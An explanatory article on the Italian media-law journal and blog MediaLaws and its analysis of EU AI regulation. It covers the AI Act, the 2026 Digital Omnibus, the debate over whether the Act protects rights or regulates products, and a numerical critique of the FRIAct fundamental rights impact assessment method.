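# MediaLaws: the Italian media-law journal and blog, and its analysis of European AI regulation

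## What MediaLaws is and the law it writes about

MediaLaws is an Italian publication on the law of media and digital technology. It consists of an academic journal, *MediaLaws – Rivista di diritto dei media*, published online three times a year with free access, and a blog in Italian and English at medialaws.eu. Oreste Pollicino, a constitutional lawyer at Bocconi University in Milan, helped found both and edits the blog. Since 2021 the blog has followed the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its best-known authors interpret the law through digital constitutionalism, the view that constitutional rights and limits on power should also shape the rules for private technology companies. Hundreds of people have written for the site, however, and the arguments in each post are its author's own.

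### Origins, editors and peer review

The blog is older than the journal. It was running by July 2011, when IP Osgoode, an intellectual property programme at York University in Toronto, began a cross-posting partnership with it. *IPilogue Teams Up With MediaLaws With First Cross-Post* (Wong and Vanderhelm, 2011) introduced it to Canadian readers as a law and policy blog based in Italy. An early post, archived beside MediaLaws' *Eu Media Law*, calls Pollicino a co-founder.

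IP Osgoode's *MediaLaws*, the Canadian archive of these cross-posts, includes author notes that identify some of the people who ran the blog in 2011 and 2012. Marco Bassini was managing editor while working as a lawyer at Baker & McKenzie in Milan. Giovanni Maria Riccio, another editor, was a professor at Salerno and a partner in a Rome law firm. Chiara Chiapuzzo, a member of the editorial board, was a legal adviser at Kellogg, the food company. They wrote about online gambling, the liability of hosting companies and new internet domain names.

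The journal followed six years later, with a first issue dated September 2017 in its entry in the international register of periodicals (ISSN Portal, *Media laws*, 2017). Pollicino founded it with Bassini, the constitutional lawyer Giulio Enea Vigevani of the University of Milano-Bicocca, and Carlo Melzi d'Eril, a Milan lawyer. Authors pay nothing to publish and release their work under a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial reuse. Pievatolo's *Rivista di diritto dei media* (2017), a message to an Italian mailing list, pointed out that this licence made the journal fully open access, not just free of charge.

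Only essays routinely go through peer review. Under the journal's rules as of 2018, the editors first check that a submission fits the journal, then send each essay to two reviewers for double-blind review. Two favourable reports lead to publication, after any revisions the reviewers request, and two unfavourable reports lead to rejection. If the reviewers disagree, the editors may call in a third. Case notes, comments on current events and book reviews don't need an outside report, though the editors can ask for one.

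The editors can also waive double-blind review for an author of special standing or for an essay they requested, as long as a note discloses it. In a September 2018 issue, eleven of the twelve essays went through review, including Pollicino's own. The editors exempted the twelfth, by Glauco Giostra of La Sapienza in Rome.

In 2018 the journal's editors came mostly from universities in Milan, with others from Salerno, Bari, Verona and Macerata, and its contact address was at a Milan law firm, ACCMS Studio Legale. Its scientific committee included three judges of Italy's Constitutional Court, three people from the data protection authority and two from AGCOM, Italy's independent communications regulator. The journal also published commentary on these bodies' decisions.

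The blog has a separate, younger staff. MediaLaws' *Who we are* names Pollicino as editor-in-chief, with Bassini, Giovanni De Gregorio and Federica Paolucci as his deputies. According to their MediaLaws profiles, Bassini now teaches fundamental rights and AI at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, De Gregorio holds a chair in law and technology at Católica in Lisbon, and Paolucci is a postdoctoral fellow at Bocconi who studies impact assessments under the AI Act. De Gregorio also wrote *Digital Constitutionalism in Europe* (2022), which sets out the approach at book length.

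Students and practitioners do part of the editing. For instance, the editor for platform regulation is a data protection and compliance specialist at the company TeamSystem, according to MediaLaws' *Letizia Comel*.

### Pollicino's public roles

Pollicino's other positions are relevant to reading his work on regulation. According to MediaLaws' *Oreste Pollicino*, he is full professor of constitutional law and AI law at Bocconi, where he directs a master's programme in the law of technology and automated systems. He is president of DICOPO, a Brussels centre for digital constitutionalism that organises events with MediaLaws. He is also a barrister before Italy's Court of Cassation, an adviser to the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) and president of the publisher Class Editori.

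Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oreste Pollicino*, an older biography last updated in February 2022, also lists a seat on the board of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It mentions legal advice to the European Commission, the Council of Europe, the OECD, the Italian Ministry of Justice and AGCOM.

Two of the bodies Pollicino has advised, ACN and AGCOM, have a direct interest in how Italy divides the supervision of technology. ACN is one of the two agencies responsible for AI under Law 132/2025, the national AI law. AGCOM coordinates Italian enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These ties are relevant to his arguments about regulators, though they don't refute them.

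### What appears on the blog

Pollicino co-founded the comparative-law blog Diritti Comparati in 2010. In an interview about it, *We had something in mind, which then changed and became something different*, Pollicino (2014) said that law reviews were too slow to react to events and that some Italian ones published people mainly through connections. He thought a blog post should be short and provocative, do without full citations, and let an author test an idea before turning it into an article. The signed analyses on MediaLaws are often more formal. Many have numbered sections and footnotes, and read like short journal articles, but they are not peer-reviewed.

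Other posts contain much less argument. Some are news notes of a few paragraphs reporting a new resolution, decision or consultation. A few reproduce speeches. The comments section headed by *Italia-Corea*, a signed commentary from autumn 2026, also includes an address by Bruno Frattasi as director of ACN. Such a speech is evidence of the agency's position, not independent analysis of it. The blog also announces new journal articles, so the same work can appear in both the blog and the journal.

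MediaLaws also publishes notices of conferences, calls for papers, courses and recordings. These notices make up 21 of the 32 entries on one archive page from 2024, so the number of posts on a subject is a poor measure of how much analysis the blog has given it.

Notices make up a smaller share of the AI Act listing on MediaLaws, about ten of 32 entries up to early 2026. The other entries give a fair picture of how the coverage changed. The oldest respond to the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021. One considers what the proposal means for banks, one by Angelica Fernandez of the University of Luxembourg discusses deepfakes, and one by Pietro Dunn and De Gregorio examines risk-based regulation. Coverage of generative AI begins with an article that looks back on the year since ChatGPT's release.

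Early contributors discussed what sort of regulation the proposed AI Act was, but later ones turned to who would apply it and when. In 2024 they wrote about the national authorities that member states had to designate, and in 2025 about the first rules to take effect and the code of practice for general-purpose models. By January 2026 the blog was reporting the opinion of the EU's data protection bodies on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's proposal to simplify the Act and delay parts of it.

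### The AI Act and the Charter

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties grow with the risk that a use of AI poses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, the official guide to the law, distinguishes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases.
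- **High risk.** These systems can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples are software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can obtain a loan. Their use is lawful, subject to the strictest duties short of a ban.
- **Limited risk.** The main duty is transparency, for example marking synthetic images and text as the product of AI.
- **Minimal or no risk.** The Act adds no specific duties for most systems, such as spam filters.

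An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or it may be part of a product, such as a medical device, that already falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The high-risk rules now start to apply on different dates for these two groups.

Duties also depend on a company's role. According to Ropes & Gray's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not users pay. A deployer uses a system in its own work. For example, a firm that sells credit-scoring software is a provider, and a bank that runs it on loan applicants is a deployer. The provider knows how the software works, but the bank knows more about who is applying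 and what a refusal would mean for them.

Large language models fit this scheme badly because one model can serve thousands of uses. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. The Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations, and it regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Providers of the most advanced models must report them to the Commission and must assess and reduce systemic risks (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Most of these providers have signed a code of practice to help them comply, but following it does not create the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

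The main EU source of the rights mentioned in the Act is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The EU institutions proclaimed the Charter in 2000, and since December 2009 it has had the same legal value as the EU treaties. It protects, among other things, private life, personal data, freedom of expression, equality and access to a court. A law may limit these rights only if it respects their essence and the limit is proportionate.

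Article 51 addresses the Charter to the EU's institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law, but does not mention companies. Lawyers therefore dispute how far Charter rights bind private parties directly, a question known as horizontal effect. Pollicino's 2018 essay in the journal discussed this question, drawing on the Court of Justice's judgments about digital privacy. A regulation can place duties on companies whether or not the Charter binds them. The AI Act does this for providers and deployers, and names fundamental rights, along with health and safety, as interests it protects.

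### What applies in December 2026

The timetable changed in the summer of 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the amendments.

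| Starting date | Rules | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight bans | Yes |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; national authorities and penalties | Yes |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual material without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time for certain older systems to meet the duty to mark synthetic content | Yes |
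| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III | No |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | No |

Under a transitional rule that qualifies the second row, providers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This is according to *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys that predates the Omnibus's adoption.

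The legislators said they postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that were to supervise and certify systems. The standards were indeed late. The European Parliament reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026. There is disagreement over whether postponement was the right response and how much it harms the people the rules are meant to protect.

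The Omnibus changed the content of the law as well as its dates, loosening some rules and tightening others. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The definition of "safety component" is also narrower, so fewer systems inside products will count as high-risk.

The new ban, however, extends the Act. Providers may not market a system intended to produce the prohibited sexual material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system to produce such material.

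Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies and banks that score credit, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use a high-risk system. This duty is among the postponed rules, so it will not apply before 2 December 2027.

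## Whether the AI Act protects rights or regulates products

Lawyers disagree about what kind of law the AI Act is. Pollicino and De Gregorio see it as part of a constitutional project to protect people's rights by limiting the power of technology companies. Critics see it as a product safety law, closer to the rules for toys and medical devices, with references to rights added. The disagreement affects whether people harmed by an AI system have a claim of their own, and how much protection the EU can give up to make compliance cheaper.

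### From digital liberalism to digital constitutionalism

According to De Gregorio, EU digital law began as market law. His 2022 book chapter *Rise of European Digital Constitutionalism* describes early data protection mainly as a way to let data circulate within the internal market, and only secondarily as a safeguard for privacy. Pollicino (2025), in an Italian essay, groups the first data protection directive with the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which shielded hosting companies from liability for illegal content they did not know about. He treats both as typical of a first period in which promoting innovation took priority over regulation.

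*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, a 2025 MediaLaws paper by Cosentini, Pollicino, De Gregorio and seven others, says that the EU has moved from "digital liberalism" to digital constitutionalism since the Digital Single Market Strategy of 2015, paying more attention to rights and freedoms. In *Road Ahead of European Digital Constitutionalism*, a later chapter of his book, De Gregorio traces the preparation for this shift to the Lisbon Treaty, which made the Charter binding, and to the case law of the Court of Justice. The 2025 paper still counts competition and economic freedoms, alongside rights, as part of the EU's digital identity.

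The constitutional argument starts from the power of private companies. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, Patroni Griffi (2026), a constitutional lawyer at Naples Federico II, writes that some of them now perform functions like those of public bodies, without the same legitimacy or controls. In his view, the largest can affect freedom and equality even more than state decisions do. If so, the reasons for limiting state power also apply to these companies.

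Under the wording of Article 51, a company's power alone does not bring it under the Charter. Cosentini and colleagues respond with case law. In *Egenberger* (2018), a Protestant organisation had turned down a job applicant who belonged to no church, and the Court of Justice held that the Charter's ban on discrimination applies directly between private parties. Later that year it held the same for the right to paid annual leave. But in *AMS* (2014), which they cite in the same list, the Court held that workers' right to information and consultation does not apply directly between private parties.

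The paper also relies on the right to have search results about oneself removed. In that case, however, the Court was interpreting a data protection directive in the light of the Charter, so Google's duty came from legislation. The judgments support direct effect for only some rights, so protection against companies has to come mostly from legislation such as the AI Act.

Rights also conflict. A bank that scores loan applicants is exercising its freedom to conduct a business, and the applicants can invoke data protection and equality. Article 52 of the Charter governs such conflicts through proportionality. A limit on a right must serve a legitimate aim, be necessary for it and not burden the right-holder too heavily. No aim justifies a limit that destroys the essence of a right. Cosentini and colleagues illustrate this with the *Schrems* litigation over transfers of personal data to the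 United States. They cite the 2020 judgment, but the finding about the essence of privacy comes from the 2015 judgment, which struck down the EU decision allowing the transfers.

### Risk regulation as a form of balancing

The AI Act relies on its risk levels rather than having a judge weigh rights case by case. Dunn and De Gregorio discussed this approach in Italian on MediaLaws. They make the full constitutional case for it in an English-language article on the GDPR (the EU's General Data Protection Regulation) and the proposals for the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

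*The European risk-based approaches* (De Gregorio and Dunn, 2022) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its size. A regulator can try to eliminate risk, reduce it to an acceptable level, reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable, or strike a proportionate balance between the risk and the cost of regulating it. De Gregorio and Dunn argue that EU digital policy takes the last approach, which they call "optimizing constitutionalism", in contrast to a "precautionary" kind that would demand maximum precautions at any cost. On this account, the legislator applies proportionality in advance to whole categories of AI, whereas a court applies it to a single dispute. Patroni Griffi likewise sees proportionality in the rule that duties become stricter as the danger to rights grows.

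The three laws differ in who assesses the risk. Under the GDPR, the organisation that handles personal data assesses the risk and chooses the safeguards, an approach that De Gregorio and Dunn call bottom-up. The AI Act proposal was top-down, because the legislator listed the sensitive uses, such as recruitment, instead of leaving companies to identify them. The Digital Services Act combines the two approaches. It sorts online services into four categories, but very large platforms assess the systemic risks of their own services and have wide discretion over how to reduce them.

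De Gregorio and Dunn analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the final AI Act is less top-down. Article 6(3) allows a provider to conclude that a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on rights themselves. Companies therefore do more of the balancing than the 2022 comparison suggests.

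I-CONnect's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, a blog post about systemic-risk rules, argues that the EU legislature may delegate only clearly defined powers and must make the major decisions about constitutional values itself. A duty to manage risks to something as contested as "civic discourse" leaves those decisions to companies and the Commission. This constitutional objection to risk regulation itself is weaker for the AI Act's bans and Annex III list, where the legislature made the choices, than for the open-ended duties on the most advanced general-purpose models.

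Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) find that EU risk regulation has moved away from its roots in the precautionary principle and relies increasingly on constitutional values instead of scientific evidence. Laboratory tests can show how much of a chemical is toxic, but no comparable test exists for harm to dignity or democracy, so it is harder for outsiders to check how such values are balanced.

A further criticism is that risk is the wrong starting point. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the AI Act weakens the protection of human rights by departing from the GDPR's "rights-based" approach. De Gregorio and Dunn, by contrast, treat the GDPR as an early example of risk regulation. Both descriptions have some basis. The GDPR adjusts many of an organisation's duties to the risk, but it also gives individuals rights, such as access to their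 data, whether or not the processing is risky. The AI Act provides far fewer rights of this kind.

### The product-safety objection

Under EU product safety law, a manufacturer must check its product against general requirements, usually with the help of technical standards, and can then sell it throughout the EU. Public authorities inspect products on the market and can order a recall. The AI Act takes the same approach to high-risk systems, and for most of the uses in Annex III the provider carries out the check itself.

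Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, trace this design through the drafting. Yeung was a member of the Commission's expert group on AI, and Smuha coordinated it. In 2019 the group recommended fundamental rights impact assessments and effective redress. The Commission's 2020 White Paper instead proposed checks modelled on those for products such as toys, radio equipment and fertilisers. Smuha and Yeung object that AI systems are embedded in complex social settings and can't be treated as stand-alone products. The objection has force for credit scoring. An inspector can examine a toy for sharp edges before anyone buys it, but whether a credit score discriminates depends partly on who applies for loans and what the bank does with the result.

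Smuha and Yeung point out that the 2021 proposal gave no rights to people subject to AI systems. In 2022 the Council proposed letting providers decide whether a listed system was high-risk, and Parliament kept that idea in 2023. Parliament also asked for remedies and rights impact assessments. Smuha and Yeung nevertheless dismiss Parliament's added references to democracy and the rule of law as "little more than rhetorical flourishes", because the product-safety foundations stayed in place. They conclude that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to providers, without adequate oversight or redress.

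The final Act contains some individual rights. Article 85 allows anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach. For most Annex III systems, Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Someone refused a loan could use Article 86 to learn what part the AI system played. But neither article gives that person a right to compensation or a new decision, so Smuha and Yeung's criticism still applies in a narrower form.

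Critics also point to the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. The Act's duties and remedies are better evidence of whether it protects rights or regulates products. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, and the Charter does not create one, so a law protecting people from companies' AI needed some other basis. The Court of Justice has long accepted that internal-market laws may also pursue aims such as public health. The AI Act also has a second basis, the treaty's article on data protection, for its limits on police use of biometric systems.

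Cosentini and colleagues concede much of the objection. They write that the Act "does not fully focus on fundamental rights" and follows a "product reliability approach". They cite for this a 2023 working paper by Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit on whether the Act is a medley of product safety and fundamental rights. They see a market approach in the Act's lack of individual rights and its concentration on providers and deployers, and they treat Article 114 as further evidence. They describe the fundamental rights impact assessment as a compromise between the internal market and rights, and as a bridge from the Act to the Charter. They also question Parliament's haste in introducing it.

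The product-safety reading therefore also appears in MediaLaws, and two leading advocates of digital constitutionalism have endorsed a version of it. The blog's listing on the AI Act also announces a more irreverent paper, Vincenzo Zeno-Zencovich's "Artificial intelligence, natural stupidity and other legal idiocies".

This concession leaves a more modest constitutional claim. The AI Act uses the methods of product law, but authorities and courts should interpret it in the light of the Charter where its wording is open. How much that adds depends on whether rights change the rules when they conflict with economic aims, which the Digital Omnibus on AI provided an opportunity to test.

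### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. The national data protection authorities sit on the EDPB, and the EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies supported the aim of simplification but warned that it must not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

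MediaLaws covered the opinion in a short news note, *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* (2026), written by Omayma Brahmi, according to MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker* (2026). Brahmi dates the proposal to 19 December 2025, a month after its actual date, and sums up the authorities' concern as "simplification without deregulation". The table compares the note's seven points with three summaries of the opinion: the EDPB's own, Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (2026), and the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

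| Subject | Brahmi's note | The authorities' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Use of sensitive data to detect bias (Article 4a) | Strict safeguards, even for a legitimate purpose | Keep the test of strict necessity; allow such use only where bias could have sufficiently serious effects |
| Registration of listed systems that providers consider not high-risk (Article 6(3)) | Lighter duties must preserve traceability and accountability | Do not delete the duty to register |
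| EU-level sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision (Article 57) | Clear governance and consistent data protection standards | Involve data protection authorities directly; give the EDPB an advisory role and observer status on the European AI Board |
| The Commission's AI Office (Article 75) | Stronger independence, transparency and coordination | Define its role clearly; leave EU institutions' systems to the EDPS |
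| Bodies protecting fundamental rights (Article 77) | Structured, timely and reciprocal cooperation with market surveillance authorities | Accept a central contact point, but as an administrative channel that leaves data protection authorities' powers intact |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Awareness-raising must not dilute companies' responsibilities | Keep the duty on providers and deployers; duties on governments may only add to it |
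| Timing of the high-risk rules | Any "acceleration or simplification" must allow safe deployment | Concern about postponement; keep delays short and consider the original dates for some duties |

Brahmi covers the right subjects but softens the authorities' opinion on three of them. Brahmi asks for traceability, which a shorter registration form could provide, but the authorities opposed abolishing registration. On literacy, the note does not make clear that the authorities wanted to keep a legal duty on companies. On timing, Brahmi warns about acceleration, but the Commission had proposed a delay, and the authorities objected to it.

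The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly addressed the authorities' concerns. Their clearest success was on sensitive data, such as information about ethnicity or health. A company may need this data to find out whether its system treats one group worse than another, but collecting it carries its own risk. The Commission had proposed letting many more companies use it this way and lowering the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The legislators kept the extension but restored the stricter test and the existing safeguards, which include a duty to delete the data after correcting the bias.

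The word "strictly" matters because the Court of Justice applies that test to limits on data protection. The authorities also wanted examples of systems outside the high-risk category that would justify the exception. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

The registration requirement also survived, in a shorter form. A provider that exempts its own system under Article 6(3) must still enter it in the EU database, document its reasoning and show the documentation to national authorities if they ask. The provider still makes the first decision, which Smuha and Yeung criticise, but the public can at least see that it has claimed an exemption.

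The recitals give data protection authorities a role in sandboxes that process personal data. They also confirm that the EDPS, not the AI Office, supervises the EU institutions' own AI systems.

The authorities had less success with AI literacy and timing. Legislators weakened companies' literacy duty, citing the burden on smaller businesses, and postponed the high-risk rules. But the transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

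De Gregorio and Dunn's idea of an optimal balance fits all these results, which is a weakness as well as a strength. Its supporters can call a stricter rule balanced because it protects rights, and a looser one balanced because it protects innovation. The constitutional reading explains more where a Charter test changed the text, as the strict necessity test did for sensitive data.

The new ban on AI that generates abusive sexual material is another example. MediaLaws' *The EU Parliament Plenary adopts text to amend the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that Parliament called for a ban on "nudifier apps" in its position of 26 March 2026. In the final recitals, the legislators follow the Article 52 test almost step by step. They acknowledge that the ban limits freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, list the rights it protects, beginning with human dignity, and conclude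 that it is proportionate and respects the essence of both freedoms.

The balancing also limited the ban, which for intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and exempts those made with consent.

Yet even this ban works through product law. The Omnibus cites only Article 114 as its specific legal basis, and providers break the ban by placing a system on the market or putting it into service. The recitals preserve victims' remedies under national law, such as those protecting their image or privacy, but the ban gives them no new claim to compensation.

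The European Parliament adopted the simplification law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Greens and The Left welcomed the new ban but said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the AI Act. The liberal Renew group and two groups on the right thought the simplification did not go far enough.

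The postponement is the best evidence for reading the AI Act as product-safety law. Legislators delayed people's protection from high-risk systems because technical standards, which are written for manufacturers, were late. They also postponed the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Cosentini and colleagues regard as the bridge between the AI Act and the Charter, although that reason hardly applies to it. A bank or public body needs information from the provider and an authority to receive its report, but it can consider whom its system might harm without a harmonised standard.

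## Whether harm to fundamental rights can be scored

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some banks and public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It lists what the assessment must contain, but does not explain how to judge whether a harm is serious or likely. Cosentini and colleagues propose a method, FRIAct, that gives an AI system a score out of 100 for each right it might affect. The arithmetic has a serious flaw, because with most of the inputs from the paper's own example, a system would pass even if grave harm to human dignity were almost certain.

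### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 covers three groups of deployers: public bodies, private companies that provide public services such as healthcare or housing, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The first two groups must assess the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, point out that private employers are exempt unless they provide public services. A retailer that screens job applicants with AI therefore needs no FRIA, although recruitment software is high-risk.

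Before first using a system, the deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they face. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if a harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change.

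The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one by the provider. It may also copy or refer to relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires, under the amended wording in RGPD's unofficial copy of the article, *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*.

*Normative Considerations on Impact Assessments in EU Digital Policy* (Chiara and Galli, 2024), a peer-reviewed article in the MediaLaws journal, compares the final text of the AI Act with Parliament's draft, which set a stricter duty. That duty would have applied to every deployer of a high-risk system, and deployers could not have used the system without a plan to reduce the risks they found. All deployers except smaller companies would have had to involve representatives of the people affected, and public authorities would have had to publish a summary.

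The final Article 27 contains none of these requirements, although in the 2024 text Annex VIII kept a version of the last one, requiring public authorities to enter a summary of their assessment in the EU database. Article 27 requires a plan for responding to harm, but does not itself forbid a deployer from using a system, however serious the risks. Lasek-Markey and Hogan add that the AI Act sets no explicit penalty for breaching Article 27.

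Two other articles also require companies to consider fundamental rights, but these duties fall on providers.

| | Article 27 (FRIA) | Article 9 (risk management) | Article 55 (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Certain deployers | Providers of all high-risk systems | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Which harms | Harm to the rights of people affected by one particular use | Harm to health, safety or rights that the system can foreseeably cause | Large-scale harm in the EU, including to public health, security and rights |
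| What they do | Describe the use, the risks and the response | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack |

All three duties can apply to one loan decision. The developer of a language model tests it for systemic risk, the provider of a credit-scoring system built on that model manages the risks of its design, and the bank assesses how the system could affect its applicants. Chiara and Galli argue that the assessments will inevitably influence each other. A bank needs the provider's information on accuracy and known limitations, and the provider needs to hear about problems that appear only in use.

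The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive may also require large companies to identify and reduce harm to human rights and the environment in their operations and value chains. Pollicino, De Gregorio, Paolucci and Marco Fasciglione wrote about its overlap with the AI Act in MediaLaws' *Compliance through Assessing Fundamental Rights* (2024). The directive covers a company's conduct as a whole, whereas a FRIA covers one use of one system.

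### How FRIAct works

FRIAct has two parts, a questionnaire about the AI system and a matrix about the rights it could affect. Cosentini and colleagues recommend completing both before deployment, then repeating them at least every 12 to 18 months.

The questionnaire begins with unscored open questions about the system's purpose, its legal classification and the people it affects. Multiple-choice questions follow on subjects such as data, transparency and human oversight, and each answer is given a risk level from 1 to 10. Often the answer sets a range, and the assessors choose a level within it. For example, a system that finds patterns in data by itself can receive anything from 4 to 10. The assessors average the levels within each section, then average the section results to obtain the Questionnaire Risk Indicator (QRI), also from 1 to 10.

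Some answers are "blocking", meaning that they suspend the assessment until someone changes the system. The pre-deployment questionnaire has 14 of them, according to the completed copy that Cosentini and colleagues attach to the paper. The assessment stops if, for instance, nobody can override the system's decisions, nobody can correct unfair behaviour, or there are no controls on the quality of its data.

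The matrix can cover all 50 rights in the Charter, with a guide that explains each right and suggests questions. For every right they consider relevant, the assessors choose values from 1 to 10 for three things:

- **Intensity** is the gravity of the worst conceivable harm. Values of 9 and 10 mean "catastrophic".
- **Effort of remediation** is the difficulty of putting the harm right. Values of 1 and 2 mean "trivial".
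- **Likelihood** is the chance that an error by the system will harm the right. Values of 1 and 2 mean "rare", and 9 and 10 mean "almost certain".

After deployment, they add a fourth value, robustness, which is 10 minus the system's accuracy on a ten-point scale. Despite the name, a higher value therefore means a less accurate system. For example, an accuracy of 80% gives a robustness of 2.

The score for each right then follows from these formulas:

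- Severity = (intensity + effort of remediation) ÷ 2
- Probability before deployment = likelihood
- Probability after deployment = (likelihood + robustness) ÷ 2
- Impact = severity × probability
- Final score = 0.3 × (QRI × 10) + 0.7 × impact

A system passes with a score below 50. From 50 up to 75, the developers must reduce or monitor the risk and repeat the assessment before continuing. At 75 or above, they can't develop the system as planned. These thresholds go beyond Article 27, which sets no level of risk at which a deployer has to stop.

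Cosentini and colleagues give impact the larger weight because it is specific to each right. They call the weights "of course arbitrary", say the same of the thresholds, and offer both as starting points for further work.

### The LoanLens example

The paper applies FRIAct to LoanLens, a fictitious system at a fictitious bank. A machine-learning model calculates a credit score from information such as repayment history, spending and wealth. A chatbot, built on another company's generative model, reports the score to bank staff and finds relevant documents for them. Staff make the final decision and can depart from the score if they explain why.

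The assessors gave human dignity an intensity of 10, reasoning that a wrongful refusal of credit can severely damage a person's sense of agency and worth. They set effort of remediation at 2 and likelihood at 1 because human oversight was strong.

| Human dignity | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| QRI | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Severity | (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 | (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 |
| Probability | 1 | (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5 |
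| Impact | 6 × 1 = 6 | 6 × 1.5 = 9 |
| Final score | 9.3 + 4.2 = 13.5 | 12.3 + 6.3 = 18.6 |

The QRI rises after deployment because the questionnaire gains a section on ownership and control. LoanLens scores 10 in that section because an outside company developed the generative model. The other eight rights in the example score the same as human dignity or slightly less, so LoanLens passes easily.

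Two of the published figures are wrong, though neither changes the overall result. For family and professional life (Article 33 of the Charter), the post-deployment impact should be 5 × 1.5 = 7.5, but the paper prints 6.75. The final score should therefore be about 17.6, not 17.03. In the questionnaire, the four scored answers on transparency average 1.5, but the paper prints 1.2, which is the average if a question marked as not applicable is counted as zero.

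### Why LoanLens passes so easily

Cosentini and colleagues do not report how the scores change with other inputs. The calculations below use the paper's formulas but do not appear in it.

Before deployment, a likelihood of 1 or 2 guarantees a pass, however severe the harm, unless an answer blocks the assessment. The worst possible questionnaire answers add 30 points. With the maximum severity of 10 and a likelihood of 2, impact is 20, which adds another 14. The total is 44, below the threshold of 50.

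LoanLens would still have passed if its assessors had set the likelihood of harm to human dignity at 9, "almost certain", and left everything else unchanged. Impact would be 54 and the final score 47.1. The score would be this low because the method averages intensity with effort of remediation, which gives a catastrophic harm a severity of only 6 when it is supposedly easy to put right. After deployment, even a system with an accuracy of zero would score only 35.4 if the other values stayed the same. Sensible assessors would revise those values too, but the formulas don't require it.

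The likelihood score of 1 is hard to accept. The bank requires its credit model to be only 80% accurate and expects about 1,000 applications a week. At that accuracy, the model would get about 200 wrong each week. Some of those errors would favour the applicant, but wrongful refusals would hardly be limited to the "exceptional conditions" by which the scale defines "rare".

The authors answer that, with human oversight, a member of staff can catch a mistake in the score before it harms the applicant. This would justify a low likelihood of harm if staff caught nearly all the mistakes. Even if they caught 90%, about 20 wrong decisions a week would remain.

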